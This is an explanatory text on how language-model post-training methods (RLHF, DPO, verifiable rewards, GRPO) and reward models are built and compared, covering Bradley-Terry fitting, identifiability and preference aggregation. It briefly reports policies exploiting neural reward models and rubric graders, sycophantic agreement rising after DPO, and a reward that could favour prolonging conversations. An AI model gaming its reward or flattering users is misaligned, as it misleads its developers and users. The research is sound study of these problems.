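# Comparing Rival Training Objectives and Reward Models on Shared Benchmarks

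## Rewards, preferences and what can be compared

Large language models first learn to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then train them further, in a phase called post-training, to follow instructions and give useful answers. This phase requires some statement of what counts as a good answer. Developers can write down a numerical reward, learn one from people's comparisons of answers, train on the comparisons directly, or judge each answer using a program or a written list of criteria. These methods are awkward to compare because a number that is central to one may not exist in another.

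### Basic terms

A policy is the model being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. For example, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and the model gives them probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 before preference training. This starting model is the reference policy. A real model spreads its probability over vastly more responses, but the same definitions apply.

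A reward function assigns a number to each response, and the policy is trained to produce responses with high numbers. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. The reference policy's average reward is then 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.7. For most open-ended tasks the true reward is unknown, so developers train a reward model to score responses instead. The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. A preference is a judgement that one response is better than another, such as "A is better than C", with no number attached.

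KL divergence measures how far the trained policy π has moved from the reference policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The sum runs over all responses y, and it is zero when the two policies agree. A policy that always answers A has a divergence of log(1/0.2), or about 1.61.

Best-of-N sampling improves a model's answers without changing the model. It draws N responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. With N = 2 and a reward model that ranks the responses correctly, the method returns A whenever at least one of the two draws is A, which has probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. It returns B with probability 0.39 and C with probability 0.25. The average reward rises from 0.7 to 1.11, with a divergence of only 0.14.

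### Costs, rewards and preferences

The terms come from fields that used them differently. Control engineers choose a formula for a cost, such as the distance from a target or the energy a machine uses, and the controller makes it as small as possible. Multiplying a cost by minus one turns it into a reward, as the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert notes in his newsletter, Interconnects. The word "reward" comes from the study of animal learning, where it measured how good an action was. Reinforcement learning adopted it for the signal that a system learns to collect by trial and error. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces these origins and points out that reinforcement learning's guarantees assume a stable reward, meaning that the same action in the same situation always earns the same number.

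The study of preferences comes from philosophy and economics. The *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 advised readers to weigh a good or an evil together with its probability, and Jeremy Bentham later proposed to weigh everything in life on a common scale. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences obey four axioms, a single utility function can represent them, and the person chooses as if to maximise its expected value. Completeness requires that the person can rank any two options. Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity and independence govern choices between gambles. Utility in this sense closely resembles a reward.

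That theorem is the main theoretical justification for treating preferences and rewards as interchangeable. The practical reason is that reinforcement learning algorithms need a number to maximise, while people often find it easier to compare two things than to score one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore used human comparisons to learn a reward function. They showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip was better. In their definition, a reward function "generates" a person's preferences if the person prefers one clip to another whenever the first clip's rewards add up to more. Once a learned reward function fits the comparisons, ordinary reinforcement learning can train an agent to maximise it.

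Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on post-training, argues that the justification does not really apply. People's preferences drift while they label data, depend on how the question looks on the screen, and have many dimensions that must be reduced to one number. This is an objection to reading a learned reward as a measurement of what people value. A reward model could fail as a measurement and still be useful to train against, and experiments can settle whether it is useful.

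### How the main methods work

OpenAI set the pattern for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with its InstructGPT models, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors supplied the human data. They wrote demonstrations, which the model learned to imitate in a stage known as supervised fine-tuning. They also ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt at a time, over a set of 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the pairs within those rankings. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so no single score per response could have matched every verdict. In the last stage the policy answered prompts that carried no human labels (31,000 of them), the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy. PPO raises the probability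 of responses that score better than expected and lowers that of responses that score worse, in steps of limited size. A further network, the value model, supplies the expectation. The basic objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, and β sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. What comes out is a trained policy, plus a reward model that can score other systems' responses.

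The penalty can change which policy scores highest. With the true rewards of A, B and C and β = 1, the reference policy scores 0.7 on this objective, a policy that always answers A scores 2 − 1.61 = 0.39, and best-of-two sampling scores 1.11 − 0.14 = 0.97. The objective therefore ranks best-of-two sampling, which gives the worst response a quarter of the time, above a policy that always gives the best response. Developers accept this because a learned reward model is reliable only on responses like those it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the policy near them.

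Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same objective but needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a policy can learn from the comparisons through a simple classification loss. The inputs are a fixed set of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, together with a reference policy and a value of β. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and makes the largest updates on pairs that the policy currently has in the wrong order. The output is a policy, which defines an implicit reward, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). If training doubles the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.4, the implicit reward of A is β log 2, or about 0.69β. A large part of DPO's appeal is that it needs less compute. In one set of experiments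 for *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented post-training recipe, a PPO run took roughly 28 hours on two nodes and a DPO run about 4 hours on one.

Training on automatic checkers replaces the reward model with a program. *Tulu 3* named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It uses prompts that each come with a way to check the answer. The Tülu team used about 30,000 of them, half of them mathematics problems with known answers and half instructions with constraints that code can test. A correct response received a reward of 10 and any other response 0, and PPO trained the policy to maximise this reward under the usual KL penalty. This method produces a policy but no learned scorer. Checkers are also coarse, so one that passes only A gives B and C the same zero, although B is better. For the Tülu model with 8 billion parameters, this stage raised the score on GSM8K,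 a test of grade-school mathematics, from 84.3 to 87.6, while the average over six safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5.

For reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used programs to check answers, because its researchers had seen models learn to exploit neural reward models during large-scale training. They also replaced PPO with a simpler algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question (16 here) and compares each one's reward with the group's average, which removes the need for a value model. For general requests, where no program can check the answer, DeepSeek did use reward models, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use risked the same exploitation.

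In *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), a program could unambiguously check the response to every training prompt, so the developers did not need a reward model, whose noise might have obscured the signal.

Checkers also make mistakes. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, distinguish false negatives, where the checker rejects a correct answer, from false positives, where it accepts a wrong one. Written rubrics extend checking to tasks without a single right answer. A language model grades each response against a list of criteria specific to the prompt. *PaperGym* (2026) notes that this takes several calls to the grading model per response, and that the policy can learn to exploit what the grader overlooks.

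Developers now commonly use several of these methods on the same model. Tülu 3 and its successor in spirit, Olmo 3, go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR. Developers also modify the methods. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the DPO stage serves mainly to raise capability, using pairs in which one response is clearly stronger than the other, so the "preferred" response need not be one that a person preferred. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage omits the KL penalty, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline that trains specialist models with GRPO and then uses on-policy distillation in place of a mixed reinforcement learning stage. In on-policy distillation, a model learns from teacher models on responses it has generated itself.

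A finished model's score therefore reflects a sequence of choices, and it can be hard to tell which one produced a given trait. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) could trace sycophantic agreement with users only by testing the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model after each training stage. The model's rate of such agreement more than doubled after DPO and persisted through RLVR.

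### Three levels of comparison

Researchers can compare rival approaches as written objectives, learned scorers or trained policies. The objective is the formula that training optimises, together with the data it refers to. Mathematics alone can sometimes show that two objectives favour the same policy. The learned scorer is the reward model, or the implicit reward in DPO, and researchers can test it on fixed pairs of responses without further training. The trained policy is the model that users interact with, and researchers compare policies using human ratings, win rates and test scores. Some methods cannot be compared at every level, because a model trained only on rewards from checkers has no learned scorer to test.

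In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) describe the reward model, the policy and the final evaluation as numerically decoupled, and warn against assuming that success in one carries over to the others. They call the resulting problem objective mismatch, a term from a branch of reinforcement learning in which a system learns to predict its environment and then plans with those predictions. In that setting, the more accurate predictor does not always produce the better controller. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) raises the same concern in robotics, where researchers judge simulated humans by how closely they resemble real ones, not by how much a robot learns from them.

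This can happen even when a reward model makes no ranking errors. Suppose a reward model gives A, B and C in the three-response example scores of 20, 10 and 0. It orders every pair correctly, so it has the same pairwise accuracy as the true rewards. But with β still at 1, always answering A now scores 20 − 1.61 = 18.39 on the RLHF objective, while best-of-two sampling scores only 11.1 − 0.14 = 10.96. Under the true rewards, best-of-two sampling scored higher.

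In InstructGPT's supervised stage, the model with the lowest held-out loss was not the one people liked most. The written objective was to predict the contractors' demonstrations, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the models began to overfit after one pass through the data, as measured by their loss on held-out demonstrations. OpenAI trained for 16 passes anyway, because further training improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings of the answers.

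## Turning human comparisons into a reward

A reward model is trained on comparisons that contain no numbers, so turning them into rewards requires an assumption about how a person's hidden rewards lead to a choice. The accuracy of the fitted rewards depends on that assumption.

### From comparisons to scores

The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. It makes the chance of preferring response y₁ to response y₂ a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

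$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Responses A, B and C from the earlier example have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and σ(1) is 0.73, so people prefer A to B 73% of the time. They prefer B to C equally often. A's reward is 2 higher than C's, so they prefer A to C 88% of the time. In this model, people make more mistakes when two responses are closer in quality.

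Developers then look for the reward function that makes the observed labels most probable. In practice they minimise the loss

$$L(r) = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where y_w is the preferred response in a comparison, y_l is the rejected one, and the sum runs over all comparisons. Under the true rewards, a label that puts A above B adds 0.31 to the loss, and a label that puts B above A adds 1.31. A function that gave every response the same score would have a loss of log 2, or 0.69, per label, so 0.69 is what a reward model scores when it has learned nothing.

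Suppose 100 people compare each pair of responses from A, B and C. A beats B 73 times, A beats C 88 times and B beats C 73 times. Training starts with all three scores at zero, which predicts 50 wins for each response in every pairing, or 100 in total. A actually won 161 times, B 100 times and C 39 times. The gradient of this loss with respect to a response's score is its predicted number of wins minus its actual number. Gradient descent therefore raises A's score, lowers C's by the same amount and leaves B's unchanged. It stops when the predicted wins match the actual ones, with scores close to 1, 0 and −1.

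Real reward models rarely have hundreds of labels for one response. They are networks trained with the same loss, and they have to score text nobody has compared. Direct preference optimisation also uses this loss, but replaces r with the implicit reward.

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that preference odds multiply, which data can contradict. If people prefer A to B by odds of 2.7 to 1, and B to C by the same odds, then under the model they must prefer A to C by odds of about 7.3 to 1. Circular preferences, or groups of people with conflicting preferences, can break this rule.

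### What the comparisons leave open

The fitted scores in the example were 1, 0 and −1, although the true rewards were 2, 1 and 0. More data would not help. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding any constant to all three leaves it unchanged. Annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, which means that every prompt can have a constant of its own:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

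For any choice of c(x), r′ fits the comparisons as well as r, so a response that scores 12 on one prompt may be worse than one that scores 3 on another. The constants come from the network's starting weights and the details of its training, and people's judgements don't determine them.

The constant does not change which policy maximises the RLHF objective, because it adds c(x) to the average reward on a prompt whatever the policy does. It also cancels when one reward model scores two policies on the same prompts, but not when the prompts differ.

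The scale of the scores is equally open. A more general version of the model includes a number λ for how reliably people pick the better response:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\lambda\,[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]\big)$$

Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with λ = 1 give the same probabilities as rewards of 20, 10 and 0 with λ = 0.1. Developers usually set λ to 1 because scaling the reward has the same effect as changing the noise (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*). The scale of the reward then depends on how consistent the annotators are. Suppose careful annotators' choices give a reward gap of 1 between responses A and B. If hurried annotators prefer A to B only 60% of the time, their choices give a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, for the same two responses. If annotators prefer A every time, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows,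 so the gap depends on when training stops.

The scale of the rewards matters more than the constant because the RLHF objective weighs reward against KL divergence. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the penalty β by ten. This is why rewards of 20, 10 and 0 favoured always answering A, while rewards of 2, 1 and 0 favoured best-of-two sampling. A developer who switches to a reward model with a different scale but keeps the same β unintentionally changes the relative strength of the penalty.

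Raw scores from two reward models therefore cannot be compared directly. If one model gives an answer 5.1 and another gives it 2.3, that does not mean the first rates the answer more highly. A model with a wider average gap between good and bad answers is not necessarily better either, since the gap may only reflect annotators who agreed more often. Researchers can compare how the models rank responses to the same prompt and the preference probabilities they predict. To compare the scores themselves, they need a distance measure that ignores offset and scale.

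### Which feedback fixes a reward

Comparisons of single responses are one kind of evidence about a reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what several kinds could reveal with unlimited data. They consider an agent that moves from state to state by taking actions and earns a reward at each step. A trajectory is a complete run, a fragment is a finite piece of one, and the return is the sum of the rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. Reward functions that would produce identical data can't be distinguished, so each kind of feedback determines the reward only up to changes that would leave the data the same.

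One such change is potential shaping, which assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. The added terms cancel along a trajectory, except for −Φ of the starting state. The total rewards of all trajectories from the same start therefore shift by the same amount, and the best behaviour doesn't change. Another such change is redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the action's average reward the same.

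The table gives the main results from Skalse and colleagues, leaving aside rewards for steps that can never happen or that the agent can never reach.

| Feedback, in unlimited supply | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations of every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Demonstrations with logistic-type ("Boltzmann") noise | Potential shaping and redistribution |
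| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Nothing |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Always the scale; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |
| Preferences between gambles over complete trajectories | The scale, and potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state |

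Under the Bradley-Terry model, noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones, because the rate at which people choose the worse option shows how far apart the two options are. If people never err, their choices show only the order. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the precise form of the noise, and that many other forms would not have the same property. Their theorems also assume that the noise level, λ, is known. If it is unknown, the comparisons do not determine the scale of the reward.

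An agent that knows only the order of outcomes can make the wrong decision. In an example from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, an agent can take a safe action worth 0, or a gamble that loses 10 half the time and otherwise wins some amount. The gamble is better than the safe action if the win is worth 11, because it averages 0.5, but worse if the win is worth 9, because it averages −0.5. Noiseless comparisons of the outcomes give the same order in both cases, with winning above safety and safety above losing, so the agent can't learn from them which action is better.

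The table also seems to conflict with the free constant for each prompt, since noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward completely. The difference comes from which comparisons people make. Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between fragments of different lengths, including an empty fragment whose return is zero. Comparing a step with the empty fragment fixes the zero point. Comparisons of complete trajectories don't fix it, but people compare runs from different starting states, so the same constant must apply to all of them. Annotators of language models seldom compare answers to different prompts, so each prompt can have its own constant.

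Most of these ambiguities are harmless when the reward is used to find an optimal policy in the environment that supplied the data, though noiseless comparisons are a notable exception. Using the reward in a new environment is riskier. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the feedback leaves redistribution open, as demonstrations do, the learned reward can take any average value for an action whose outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment. The proof requires rewards that depend on the outcome as well as the action. All these results depend on the assumption that people behave exactly as the learning algorithm expects, and a developer cannot use them to determine how much can be learned from a data set of realistic size.

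### Comparisons, demonstrations and corrections as choices

Different kinds of feedback can also inform a single reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose to read every piece of feedback as a choice that a person made from a set of options, approximately in line with their reward. This requires two things from the researcher. One is the set of options C, which may be explicit or only implied. The other is a grounding function ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour, because the reward applies to behaviour and not to words or pushes. The probability of choosing option c is then

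$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C}\exp\big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\big)}$$

where ξ is a trajectory and λ again measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Jeon and colleagues derive this formula as the least committal description of a person who comes, on average, within some fixed distance of the best reward. The greater the distance, the smaller λ.

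In a comparison, the set of options contains the two behaviours shown and ψ leaves them unchanged, so the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. In a demonstration, the set contains every trajectory the person could have shown. When a person corrects a moving robot by pushing its arm, the options are all the pushes the person could have made. ψ maps each push to the robot's planned path, smoothly bent to pass through the new point while keeping its start and end points fixed. Switching a robot off is also treated as a choice, in which the person preferred the path so far, followed by standing still, to the path the robot was about to complete.

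If we know how probable a piece of feedback is under each possible reward, we can use Bayes' rule to update our beliefs about the reward. For example, a researcher might know that the rewards of A, B and C are either 2, 1 and 0 or 0, 1 and 2, and consider the two equally likely. With λ = 1, a person prefers A to B with probability 0.73 under the first order and 0.27 under the second, so seeing that preference raises the researcher's belief in the first order from 0.5 to 0.73. If the person could instead write any of the three as a demonstration and writes A, the probabilities are 0.67 and 0.09, and the belief rises from 0.5 to 0.88. The demonstration is stronger evidence because the person also chose A over C.

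One kind of feedback can provide information that another kind doesn't. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal, their choice shows whether they mind the robot crossing the rug, but not how much the goal matters. A demonstration also shows that the goal is worth reaching, because the person could have shown a path that missed it. A correction to a path that reaches the goal gives no information about the goal, because every corrected version also ends there.

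The scheme interprets demonstrations and comparisons in the same way, but the researcher has to guess the options behind a demonstration. To read InstructGPT's demonstrations and rankings as evidence about one reward, the researcher would have to decide what else each contractor could have written. If the researcher wrongly assumes that a contractor could have written a perfect proof, its absence will look like evidence that the contractor does not value proofs. The researcher also has to assume a separate λ for each kind of feedback, and these values set how much a demonstration counts relative to a comparison.

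### Summed reward and regret

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people prefer the clip whose rewards add up to more. Researchers call this sum the partial return. With ξ₁ and ξ₂ as two stretches of behaviour,

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t \in \xi_1} r_t - \sum_{t \in \xi_2} r_t\Big)$$

Knox and colleagues argue that people judge something else. A short clip shows where an agent starts and ends as well as what happens in between, and people can see whether it is heading for success or trouble. Knox and colleagues therefore propose regret, which measures how far a stretch falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let V*(s) be the total reward that an optimal policy would expect to collect from state s onwards. If actions have predictable outcomes, a stretch that starts in s₀ and ends in s_n has

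$$\text{regret}(\xi) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t \in \xi} r_t + V^*(s_n)\Big)$$

and the preference probability becomes σ(regret(ξ₂) − regret(ξ₁)).

For example, a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal. It starts five steps away, so V* is −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal and ends three steps away. Its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In the other clip it takes two steps in the wrong direction and ends seven steps away, with a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The partial return is −2 in both clips, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. The regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

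The two models can also rank two clips in opposite orders. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. Regret favours the car that escapes, but partial return favours the one heading for the wall, because the scrape reduces reward within the clip and the coming crash does not.

When outcomes depend partly on luck, Knox and colleagues define regret by the quality of each decision rather than its outcome. They use Q*(s, a), the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and add up V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over the steps. This assumes that people would still judge a good decision to be good after it turned out badly. They acknowledge that people may judge by decisions or by outcomes, depending on their training and on how the question is presented in the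 interface.

The two formulas agree when people compare single responses to the same prompt, because nothing follows either response and regret is therefore a constant minus the reward. The formulas differ when people judge part of a conversation or part of an agent's work on a long task.

### Proofs and human judgements

Knox and colleagues compare the preference models by identifiability. A model is identifiable if unlimited comparisons generated by it are always enough to recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves that the regret model is identifiable. Optimal stretches have zero regret and all others have more, so the optimal ones rank highest. These stretches show which actions are optimal in each state, which determines the optimal policies. The proof holds whether or not people's choices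 are noisy.

Partial return fails in at least three situations. Without noise, it cannot determine the better choice in gambles, such as between a safe 0 and an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. It also fails when tasks can end after different numbers of steps. Changing the robot's reward from −1 to +1 per step adds the same amount to every clip of equal length, so it changes no preference, but a robot that earns 1 point per step will avoid the goal forever. It also fails when each clip is a single step, because the comparisons then carry no information about the discount factor, even though it can affect which policy is best.

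The results from Skalse and colleagues are more favorable to summed reward because they allow comparisons between fragments of different lengths and take the discount factor as given. The choice between summed reward and regret therefore depends partly on which comparisons the researchers collect. Identifiability in this sense is also a weak requirement, because it does not determine the scale of the rewards, which matters under RLHF's KL penalty.

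Knox and colleagues then tested the models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Subjects learned to steer a delivery van across a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road. Coins brought small gains and roadblocks small losses. The subjects then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After removing subjects who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

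Because the researchers had taught the subjects the reward function, they could calculate each model's predictions. On held-out data, partial return had an average loss of 0.62 and regret 0.57, against 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to a typical probability for people's actual answers of about 54% under partial return and about 57% under regret. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because subjects could also answer "same". A separate test supports the central idea more directly. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the route that improved the van's position more, with a correlation of at least 0.3.

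The gap between the rewards learned under the two models was largest when data were scarce. Both models always led to near-optimal driving with about 180 preferences or more, but the regret model did so more often with roughly 18 to 90. The partial return model's results also depended on a second batch of comparisons, which Knox and colleagues collected solely to improve them. Without that batch, the model led to worse driving than random moves. A drawback of the regret model is that computing regret requires an estimate of optimal behaviour every time the reward changes during training. Their method handled this on a small grid with six reward components, a much simpler setting than a language model.

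### When the learned reward is really an advantage

If people judge by regret, most preference-based training has rested on the wrong model, and yet it often works. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, offer an explanation. Both preference models add up some number for each step and compare the totals. An algorithm that assumes partial return fits that number and treats it as the reward. If people judge by regret, what it has actually fitted is the optimal advantage:

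$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

An action's advantage is how much better or worse it is than the value a policy usually expects from that state. For an optimal policy, the advantage is zero for the best action and negative for the rest. In the robot example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0. A step away has an advantage of −2, because the robot loses one move going out and another coming back. The true reward is −1 for either step.

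Using this advantage as a reward gives the same optimal policies as the true reward, provided that its maximum is exactly zero in every state. The best total an agent can then achieve from any state is zero, which it gets by taking the best action at each step, and the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. Learning is also easier, because the reward for each step already accounts for what the step leads to. In tests on grid tasks, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from the fitted advantage than from the true reward.

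A fitted advantage rarely has a maximum of exactly zero, because adding a constant to every step does not change the loss. Suppose the fit is 1.5 too high, so a step towards the goal scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. These scores should not be added up, because a robot that maximizes their undiscounted sum gains 1 point each time it steps back and forth, and so never finishes. A robot that takes the highest-scoring action at each step still goes to the goal.

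Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 learning runs on 90 small grid tasks, using simulated preferences based on regret. They compared acting directly on the fitted scores with treating the scores as rewards to accumulate. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, they had correctly predicted the better method from whether the best loop through the grid earned a positive or negative total. The differences in the other two were small. They could push the maximum fitted score towards zero by including in the comparisons steps after a task has ended, which earn nothing. This reduced the problem but didn't remove it, and they warn against simply trusting the partial-return assumption, because the fitted reward often has an arbitrary bias towards ending or prolonging a task.

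The same analysis gives a different reading of reward models for chatbots. RLHF trains the policy to maximise the score of each reply separately, even though conversations last for many turns. This ignores the rest of the conversation if the score is a reward, but it is correct if the score is an advantage, which already includes the reply's later consequences. The code is the same under both readings. Which one is right depends on whether annotators considered those consequences when they compared the replies, and the comparisons alone do not show that. The free constant would matter again if a developer added up a reward model's scores over a whole conversation. If typical scores were positive, each extra turn would raise the total, so the policy would be rewarded for keeping the user talking.

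### Training people to fit the model

The researchers above all look for the model that describes people best. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead try to change how people judge, so that their answers fit the model the algorithm assumes. They aim to change only how a person turns their underlying reward into a preference, not the reward itself. They again use a delivery van on a grid and teach subjects its reward function, so they know what a correctly learned reward should look like.

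In the simplest experiment, groups of 39 and 43 people saw either each route's partial return or its regret, but were not told to use it. A control group of 42 saw neither number. Each display moved people's preferences towards the corresponding model (p < 0.01), and the algorithms learned better rewards from those preferences. Calculating these numbers requires the true reward, which nobody knows in practice, so the experiment shows only that people can be influenced.

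Training the people who give preferences is more practical. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught groups of ten people to calculate partial return or regret, gave them practice with feedback, and then collected their preferences. Both groups' preferences moved towards the model they had been taught (p < 0.01). When people trained on the delivery task and then gave preferences on a spaceship game, training in partial return still had a clear effect but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect fatigue was the cause, since regret is harder to calculate. They also note that untrained people's preferences on the new task already fitted the regret model better than the trained group's fitted partial return, which is further evidence that regret describes how people judge.

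The simplest intervention was to change the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which points to partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which points to regret. With nine people in each group, the partial-return question had a small but significant effect (p < 0.05), and the regret question had no statistically significant effect. In a version of the task with random tunnels, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to direct attention to expected outcomes, but the only significant shift it produced was towards regret. It is notable that a few words can change the data at all, but in groups this small, a few unusual people could greatly affect the results.

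Teaching people to follow the assumed preference model did not always improve the learned reward. On the delivery task, the group taught to judge by partial return followed that model closely, but the algorithm that assumed partial return learned a worse reward from their preferences than from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return's identifiability problems. A low loss shows that people's answers match the assumed formula, but here those answers left out information the algorithm needed.

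On the grid, the researchers could detect this because they knew the true reward. A developer training annotators for a chatbot has no such check. If a new question makes annotators more consistent, it may have removed confusion or stopped them from reporting something they cared about, and the loss falls in both cases. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest treating preference labels as survey answers, and cite evidence that annotators change their answers when they believe the answers will train a system. They also suggest collecting separate data sets with different questions. Asked about outcomes, people would say that winning a lottery is better than losing it, but asked about decisions, they would say that buying the ticket was a mistake. The wording of the question also matters when comparing two methods on the same human data, because it can favour whichever method assumes that people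 judge in the way the question encourages.

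## Preferences that fit no single reward

If annotators want different things, their labels may not reflect any single reward. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those labels still gives every response a score, but the score depends on who supplied the labels and which pairs they compared.

### Five annotators and three responses

Suppose three annotators rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. If each annotator compares every pair once, A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0. Voting theorists call A the Condorcet winner because it wins all its head-to-head votes.

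| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 | −0.93 |

The Bradley-Terry fit gives B the highest score because it has to match each response's total wins, and B has 7 out of 10 against A's 6. The fitted scores predict that people choose B over A 58% of the time, although only 40% of these annotators do. A policy trained on these scores with a weak enough KL penalty would nearly always answer B.

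The order of A and B also depends on C. With annotators' preferences unchanged, A gets the higher score if the developer drops C from the data, or if annotators compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare either one with C.

Here any reward that ranks A above B above C agrees with every majority, but the fit doesn't find one. When the majority preferences form a cycle, no such reward exists. In the standard example, which Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) use in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, a third of people rank A over B over C, a third rank B over C over A, and a third rank C over A over B. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. All three responses have an average win rate of 0.5, so the fit gives them equal rewards and predicts an even split on every pair. Its loss is 0.69 per label, no better than guessing,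 while a model that predicted the three win rates correctly would reach 0.64.

Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, a single reward can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. Each person in the example is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the developer pools their answers.

### Reward learning as a vote count

The result for the five annotators is an instance of a theorem. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. It could be the annotator's identity or the instructions they were following. They assume unlimited labels on uniformly random pairs, and a reward function that can take any form. The fitted reward then ranks responses by their Borda count:

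$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

where 𝒜 is the set of responses and a response counts as tying with itself. This is equivalent to a well-known voting rule of the same name. The proof rests on the matching of wins described above: a response's predicted wins rise with its score, so the order of the scores has to be the order of the wins.

A Borda count measures how many people prefer a response, not how strongly they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for American students applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value when the assistant mentions the grant, and 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 units on average, but it wins only 20% of the votes, so the reward model learns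 to score it lower than leaving the grant out.

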